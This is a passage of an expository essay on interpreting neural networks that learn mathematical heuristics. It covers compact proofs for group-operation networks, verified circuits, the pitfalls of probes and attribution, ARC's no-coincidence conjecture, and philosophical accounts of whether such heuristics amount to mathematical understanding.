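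Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both accounts had missed. A representation's matrices can permute a small set of vectors. For S₅, one such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. For S₄, the vectors point to the corners of a tetrahedron, which they extracted from a network's weights. A neuron built from such a set has both the representation property and the coset property, and Wu and colleagues proved that any neuron with both properties must have this form.

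Their account also explains why networks trained on S₅ learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same dimension, which had been a puzzle. The smallest suitable set of vectors has 5 members for the first representation and 10 for the second. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so the first representation takes at least 25 neurons and the second at least 100.

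Wu and colleagues then repeated the coset interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the effects were in the same direction as before. Passing an intervention test is therefore weaker support for an explanation than it appears, although failing one is still strong evidence against it.

### Scoring an explanation by a proof

To judge between the accounts, Wu and colleagues used compact proofs, a method from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues' *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The method tries to prove that a network gives the right answer on at least a certain share of its inputs. Running the network on every input establishes its exact accuracy, but this is slow. A correct explanation of how the network works should allow a shorter proof. The explanation scores well if the proof is short and the accuracy it guarantees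 is close to the network's true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as testing an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

For S₅, the proof has three steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Its symmetry means that checking one pair of permutations covers all 14,400.
2. Calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
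3. Count the pairs for which the right answer's lead is bigger than that possible difference.

A wrong explanation makes the possible difference large and the guarantee weak, but it can't make the guarantee false, because the second step measures the real network.

Over 100 trained networks, checking every pair took 2.20 seconds on average, and the proof based on sets of vectors took 0.75 seconds. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half, and many of those visibly departed from the explanation, for example by using only part of the required pairs of vectors. All 100 networks had both the coset property and the representation property, so without the proofs they might all have seemed equally well understood.

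The coset explanation gave a guarantee of 0% every time. That counts against it as a complete account, but doesn't refute it. Wu and colleagues had to make worst-case assumptions about everything it left open, and they accept that some may have been stronger than necessary. The representation account, which left out how the network multiplies its matrices, gave no useful guarantee either.

Theory can sometimes make such checks unnecessary. *Math for AI safety* describes a result by Marchetti and colleagues about networks whose function determines their weights up to a change of coordinates at each neuron. If the weights also have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, they form the group's Fourier transform, and anyone can read the group's multiplication table from them. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies whether a network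 trained to combine the elements of any finite group will learn that group's irreducible representations.

### The problem of noise

Gross and colleagues developed compact proofs on a simpler task, finding the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Their networks give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one less than it, then copy the number that gets the most. If the list contains 60 and 58, 60 gets about 12 times as much attention as 58.

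There are 16.8 million possible lists. Checking them all takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gives the true accuracy, an average of 99.92% over 151 networks. A proof that treats the network's attention and copying separately only has to cover lists with at most three different numbers. It takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%. Proofs that rely on more of the explanation take only 2 to 4 million operations, but the better ones guarantee lower bounds of 61% to 70%.

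The guarantees get weaker because the explanation isn't exact. In the part of the network that compares numbers, one component is about 620 times as big as the next largest, and the explanation covers only that one. The others look like noise, but a proof still has to account for them. Unless someone knows how they combine, the proof has to cover the worst case, in which they all push the output towards the wrong answer at once.

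Suppose that 100 unexplained components each raise or lower the right answer's lead by 0.02. If they do so independently, their total effect will usually be less than 0.4, but in the worst case it is 2. A network with a lead of 1 would almost never make a mistake, but the proof could not guarantee its answers because it must allow for the worst case. This problem gets worse in bigger networks, since the worst cases accumulate from one component to the next.

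A search policy would need a different measure, because there is often no single correct move. One could try to prove how often a short rule chooses the same move as the policy. For TrueDegree, the guaranteed rate of agreement could not exceed about 48%, the rate measured between it and its agent.

### Circuits with guarantees

Many explanations name a circuit, meaning a subset of a network's components that is supposed to produce some behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing all the other components at zero or at their average values and running it on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead required a proof that the circuit's output stays close to the full network's for every input within a small distance of chosen inputs. They joined the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input, and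 used a program for verifying neural networks to look for the proof.

They compared the two approaches on four small image networks. Only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits chosen by sampling stayed close to the full network throughout these neighbourhoods. All the verified circuits did, and they were only slightly larger. On traffic signs, for example, they averaged 29.6 components against 28.9. Finding a verified circuit took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, while sampling took less than a third of a second.

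Hadad and colleagues also show that a circuit can seem to have no unnecessary components when it does. For example, a network might add several components and output only whether the total is odd or even. Suppose one component equals the input x₂ and two others both equal x₁. Together they compute x₂, because the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, so all of them seem necessary. But removing both copies of x₁ leaves one component that still computes x₂.

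In the same example, a component equal to x₁ and another equal to x₁ + x₂ can also be combined to give x₂. The network therefore contains two circuits that share no components and both match it perfectly. Guaranteeing that a circuit agrees with the network doesn't establish that it is the only correct explanation.

### Why does the rule work?

None of these checks explains why a heuristic suits its problems. The best way to test a proposed cause is to vary it. Zhong and colleagues suspected that networks use the Pizza when they can't easily multiply, so they varied the strength of attention from none to the normal amount. As attention got stronger, networks switched sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched only at higher strengths.

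TrueDegree passed a test on systems that were not binomial, but a similar experiment could examine why it succeeded. The experiment would vary how far the degree of the S-polynomial falls below the degree of L, the least common multiple that the Degree rule uses. If this gap explains TrueDegree's success, its lead over Degree should grow as the gap widens. If every starting polynomial has all its terms in one degree, there is no gap and the two rules are equivalent, except when an S-polynomial is 0.

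A theorem could replace the experiment if it covered the rule's average performance on a defined population of problems. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) gives an example for modular addition, proving that idealised networks whose hidden units are waves with random starting points become perfectly accurate as the number of units grows. The proof compares the right answer's expected lead with the random variation in that lead, so it also explains why more units help. The result holds for networks using cosine waves, square waves or both, so it doesn't show which of these designs a trained network resembles.

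*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) predicts that theories of deep learning will favour accurate predictions of average behaviour over worst-case guarantees. That seems right for heuristics too, because people use heuristics to save time on typical problems and can tolerate an occasional slow one.

### Common mistakes

Attribution scores can look sensible even when they have nothing to do with what a network learned. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), cited in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), proposed checking this by replacing the trained weights with random ones and recalculating the scores. If the scores hardly change, they reflect the input or the network's design rather than its training. The SHAP vote on variable orders could be tested similarly, by retraining the four models on shuffled answers.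 If SumMaxV still came first, we would learn little from its ranking.

The addition networks show that a probe can find information the network doesn't use. The first layer of Nanda and colleagues' network contained six frequencies, but the later layers made significant use of only five. Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network had six circles. Three of them gave 99.7% accuracy by themselves, and the other three only 16.7%. A probe would have found all six. Barez and colleagues discuss two safeguards. In a control task, the probe has to learn arbitrary labels, and if it does almost as well on those, its success on the original task reflects its own flexibility. Amnesic probing removes the information the probe found and tests whether the network's behaviour changes.

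Scores should also be compared with a random baseline. In the PatternMiner study, this comparison weakened the evidence for the best autoencoder feature. The probe that scored 84% in the zeta map study had no such baseline.

Another mistake is to test a rule on the same data used to choose it. Suppose 120 rules are equally good and their benchmark times differ only by chance. If those differences are independent and follow a bell curve, the best rule will look about two and a half standard deviations better than average. The effect was probably smaller for T1, because the 120 triples behind it shared features.

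### The model or the world?

In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) raise a doubt similar to Oh and Jin's. They question interpretability as a route to scientific discovery because it interprets "the *model*, not the *world*". Their clearest example comes from Vafa and colleagues, who trained networks that predicted the orbits of planets accurately. Probing indicated that these networks had not learned Newton's mechanics, and even a perfect interpretation can't extract a law that a network hasn't learned. Similarly, attention patterns in some models of gene activity reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control others. Posner and colleagues conclude that training has to encourage a model to learn reusable mechanisms.

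Mathematicians can reply that a proved statement, such as the knot theorem, no longer depends on the model that suggested it. For the group networks, Chughtai and colleagues proved that the trace picks out the right product, and they knew of no earlier description of the algorithm. Stander and colleagues then argued that the networks don't work that way, but this doesn't affect the theorem.

The reply only covers statements that someone has proved, so a rule that merely works well, such as AvgAvgV, is still open to the objection. The reply also doesn't guarantee that a network will yield anything worth proving. For instance, the network that solved 2-SAT by brute force contained no better algorithm.

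## Does every heuristic that works have an explanation people can grasp?

The network that solved 2-SAT by brute force may simply have been a poor place to look. The hope that successful networks contain mathematics worth extracting rests on a more general argument:

1. A heuristic that does far better than chance does so for a reason.
2. The reason is a regularity in the problems.
3. People can state that regularity briefly.

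Some of these three premises are much less secure than others. If all three are true, every good search policy has a short piece of mathematics that explains why it works, and anyone who fails to find it hasn't looked hard enough.

### Outrageous coincidences

Nobody has proved that the digit 3 makes up 10% of the decimal expansion of π. Mathematicians believe it anyway, because a figure like 11% would be an outrageous coincidence and there is no sign of anything that could cause it. Timothy Gowers turned this attitude into the principle that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. The reason can be an informal argument that makes the fact unsurprising without proving it.

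Neyman proposed a precise version in 2025, in *A computational no-coincidence principle* from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for ways to explain the behaviour of neural networks. This version concerns reversible circuits, which turn a string of 0s and 1s into another of the same length without losing information. The strings have 3n digits, and the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

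When n = 10, about a million of the possible inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit acted like a random shuffle of all the strings, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them would. The chance that none would is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits nevertheless have no such input. The simplest has a NOT gate, which swaps 0 and 1, on every wire. An input ending in ten zeros then always gives an output ending in ten ones, and anyone who looks at the circuit can see why.

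The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that reads a circuit and a short piece of advice, such as "every wire has a NOT gate". For every circuit with the property, some advice would make the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice would.

The 99% makes the conjecture much weaker. For any logical formula, one can build a circuit that leaves the last n digits unchanged if the first n satisfy the formula, and flips all of the last n otherwise. This circuit has the property exactly when the formula has no solution. If the program never accepted a circuit without the property, every formula with no solution would have a short proof that it has none. This would mean that NP = coNP, which ARC's researchers and most complexity theorists think is false.

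With the 99%, the program only has to recognise structure that could produce the property. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n digits alone and scrambles the rest. It has about a 37% chance of having the property by luck. The program would presumably have to accept all circuits of this kind, including the majority that lack the property, because some do have it. Accepted advice is therefore evidence that a circuit has the property, but it doesn't prove it.

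The conjecture is still open. According to a forum version of the post, researchers at the Alignment Research Center formulated it in 2023 and haven't worked on it directly for a while. In the discussion of the post, they report that small circuits with the property had obvious structure. They also proved a similar statement about counting triangles in graphs, but decided that triangles were too simple to be informative. They acknowledge that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. They suspect that if it is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some enormous circuit has the property by chance.

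Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, began extending the conjecture from circuits to neural networks. They needed random networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, because otherwise a strange pattern in the outputs would not be very surprising. They found that wide networks behave this way exactly when the function each unit applies is nonlinear and averages zero over inputs drawn from a bell curve. The popular ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, meets this condition only if about 0.4 is subtracted from it. They propose treating it as a coincidence when no input in a chosen set makes every output negative. In their view, if the conjecture is false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits are common and that we should expect some inside AI models.

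One commenter on the original post objected that most true statements have no shorter explanation than "we checked it and it's true". The reply was that a fact needs a reason only if it is too unlikely to have turned up by chance among all the candidates. For example, if 1,024 statements each have a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck.

Training tries out many versions of a network and keeps those that do well, so a learned heuristic may owe its success to luck. Testing it on new problems removes most of that worry. On new systems, the Gröbner basis agent of Peifer and colleagues needed less than half as many additions as random choice. Chance in which systems were drawn would typically shift its average by only about 0.3 additions, so its success certainly has a cause beyond luck.

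The cause may still be partly luck, though. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a circuit with 100 binary input digits that outputs 1 for 49% of its inputs. If all the digits mattered, there would be too many possible inputs for the missing 1% to be chance. But if only the first ten digits affect the output, there are just 1,024 cases, and getting a 1 in 502 of them instead of the expected 512 is unremarkable. The full explanation is one sentence about the ten digits, followed by a table that nobody can shorten. A heuristic could succeed for a similar reason.

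### Whose regularity is it?

A learned heuristic can work because of patterns in the training problems that don't reflect the underlying mathematics. Much of the success of the networks that guide Vampire may come from the way each library encodes its statements, and some models for choosing variable orders had mostly learned which order was the most common answer.

How people assembled the problems matters. Peifer and colleagues drew random binomials by a fixed procedure, so any regularity in those systems is a mathematical fact that someone could in principle prove, even if it interests nobody outside that experiment. A library like Mizar records what people chose to formalise and how, and algebra would not predict those choices. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* makes a similar distinction for chatbots, since one can only find out how often people ask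 for help with homework by measuring it.

A single rule can depend on both kinds of regularity. TrueDegree relies on the theorem that, under the orders the rule is meant for, a remainder never has a higher degree than its S-polynomial. It also relies on low-degree remainders being useful for the rest of the computation, a tendency that may be weaker in systems from real applications than in random ones.

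Knowing which part is which has practical value. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, the centre's executive director, argues that because we don't understand why a neural network works, we have no idea which changes in its inputs might stop it working. So the problems usually share a regularity, as the optimistic argument requires, but it may hold only for those in the training set.

### Ten thousand weak cues

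The claim that people can state the regularity briefly is the hardest to defend. For example, a heuristic might choose between a good move and a bad one by following the majority of a large number of cues, each of which favours the good move 51% of the time, independently of the others.

| Number of cues | Good moves chosen |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 101 | 58% |
| 1,001 | 74% |
| 10,001 | 98% |

With 10,001 cues the heuristic is excellent, and we understand how it works. But removing any one cue lowers its success rate by only about a thousandth of a percentage point, so an ablation study would find no important component, and attribution would give every cue the same tiny score. Keeping only 101 of the cues to make the rule usable would leave a heuristic that barely beats a coin toss. "Add up the cues" is a short and faithful description, but a person can't apply it without the whole list.

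Real cues are rarely independent, and if they have a common cause, that cause may be the short rule. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the question of whether such a rule exists when a network learns separate facts such as "apples fall down" and "pears fall down". A theory of gravity replaces both facts and many more, but no theory replaces a list of people's names.

Mathematics has at least one example of weak cues with a common cause. Number theorists who search for elliptic curves of high rank, meaning curves with many independent rational solutions, count each curve's solutions modulo thousands of primes. High-rank curves tend to have slightly more solutions modulo each prime, so the counts together are a good guide to rank, though a single count is almost useless. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture relates all these small excesses to one number, the rank. Someone who found a network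 adding up thousands of such counts could therefore explain its heuristic in a sentence.

Even a short description can be useless to a person. *A Mike's-Eye View* points out that the rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed in principle specify AlphaZero completely. Running that short program would reproduce every weight in the network, and so every good move it makes, but nobody would learn any chess strategy from reading it.

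The researchers who most firmly believe that networks have explanations don't expect people to understand those explanations. *Competing with sampling* allows that an explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, since its intended reader is an algorithm. Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations in this sense, but he puts the chance that finding them is about as easy as training the networks below 50%. One reason for caution is that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code beyond what the program does. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by watching networks during training, but according to *A Mike's-Eye View*, its researchers don't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of identifying structure and using it.

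So the third premise can fail even when the first two are true, and people have to test it case by case. One test is to shrink the network until its performance drops. For choosing S-pairs, four hidden units were enough to do much better than TrueDegree. A network that small is unlikely to rely on thousands of essential cues, so a better short rule may well exist. The network that chose swaps for Schubert problems seems less likely to yield one. It still solved most pairs of problems with its four most influential attention heads switched off, which suggests that its computation is spread over many parts.

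### When does a rule count as understanding?

Avigad (2026) argues in *Mathematical Understanding* that understanding a piece of mathematics means having certain abilities, such as a student's ability to give examples of groups, tell different types apart and apply the standard theorems. He deliberately ignores whether a brain, a program or a network provides the abilities. He also describes understanding as what guides a reasoner through an overwhelming number of possible steps, which is close to the definition of a good search policy. By this standard the network may already understand something. If someone extracts a short rule from it, the question is which abilities people gain from studying it.

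With TrueDegree, people can choose S-pairs without the network, apply the rule to polynomials of any length, and design new rules that examine S-polynomials, as Shafiq and colleagues did. They still can't predict which systems from applications such rules will handle better than Sugar does.

The scaffolding map adds less, because people could already compute the zeta map by hand. Avigad's example of a real advance is Riemann's work on the zeta function (unrelated to the zeta map), which enabled others to prove the prime number theorem in 1896. Starting from the peaks of a Dyck path would count as an advance of that kind only if it made a new proof possible.

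Hamami and Morris, in *Understanding in Mathematics*, set a more specific test for proofs. A reader understands a proof if she can reconstruct the plan behind it. To do this, she must identify how the author broke the main goal into smaller ones and be able to reproduce the reasoning behind each choice. Their toy example is a proof that n² + 3n is always even. The plan is to show it for even n and for odd n, then combine the two. Besides checking the algebra in both cases, the reader has to see why one would split the problem that way, for instance because the claim is about evenness and substituting 2k or 2k + 1 makes a factor of 2 appear.

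The short proof that compares the scaffolding map with the known level-by-level sweep passes this test easily, because the comparison and the choice to start the markers at the peaks both have clear reasons. But people wrote that proof, and a reader can master its plan without knowing how the network computes the map.

TrueDegree has no proof to understand, so the account doesn't strictly apply. A looser test is whether a person could reproduce the reasoning behind the rule. TrueDegree passes, since its reasoning refines the reasoning behind Degree. AvgAvgV, the averaged degree that came second in the SHAP vote, fails because nobody has given a reason for taking those averages.

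De Toffoli and Duede (2026) responded to OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can develop a singularity. OpenAI released a Lean version and a manuscript. De Toffoli and Duede distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, share and build on. A solution needs both. Without the second, they argue, all we have is an answer, and they thought it unclear whether the Navier–Stokes manuscript offered more than that. (Tao's reconstruction of the Jacobian counterexample shows how people can sometimes supply the missing part.)

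The scaffolding map meets both of De Toffoli and Duede's requirements, although it solves a problem that already had other solutions. TrueDegree is the reverse of the case they worry about, because its idea is easy to grasp but no theorem proves that it saves work. They warn about this too, because a persuasive idea without a complete proof can block progress when others need to rely on it. The danger seems small for a selection rule, because no later theorem depends on the rule being good.

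### Knowing how to proceed

All three accounts could undervalue a rule that works for no known reason. Philosophers have long distinguished knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something, a distinction Avigad traces to Gilbert Ryle. An experienced mathematician can often tell which lemma to try first but would struggle to say why. If we call that judgement knowledge, it seems we should call AvgAvgV knowledge too, since anyone can calculate it and it performed well on most of the problems people tried it on.

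Avigad's views moved in this direction. Twenty years ago he focused on explicit methods because he saw no way to say anything substantial about intuition, and he conceded that this might miss "the conceptual forest for the syntactic trees". He now thinks machine learning offers a view of the forest. Provers that follow explicit rules have trouble choosing among the possible steps, while networks trained on experience can suggest a promising direction even when they get the details wrong.

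The strongest point in favour of this view is that heuristics only have to suggest what to try next. Expert intuition can be badly wrong about what is true. The bunkbed conjecture, from 1985, concerns two identical copies of a network, one above the other, joined by vertical posts. It states that if connections fail at random, a point is at least as likely to stay connected to another point on its own level as to that point's twin on the other level. Gladkov, Pak and Zimin (2025), in *The bunkbed conjecture is false*, call the conjecture "natural and intuitively obvious" and refute it with a graph of 7,222 points. An intuition about what to try next can be wrong just as often and do much less harm, because it only wastes time.

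When the rule stays inside a network, it is less clear who has the knowledge. Someone who runs the full Gröbner basis agent gets good choices without an explanation, and can't adapt those choices to a different algorithm or teach a student to make them. The small version with four hidden units is a harder case, because a patient person could work out its scores with a calculator and choose pairs well without any software. By Avigad's standard, that person would have gained one ability but few of the others that usually come with it.

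One missing ability is noticing when the rule no longer applies. An expert who relies on intuition often recognises that a problem is unfamiliar and slows down. The 2020 agent instead kept scoring pairs of longer polynomials as if they were binomials, and the scores contained no sign of the mistake.
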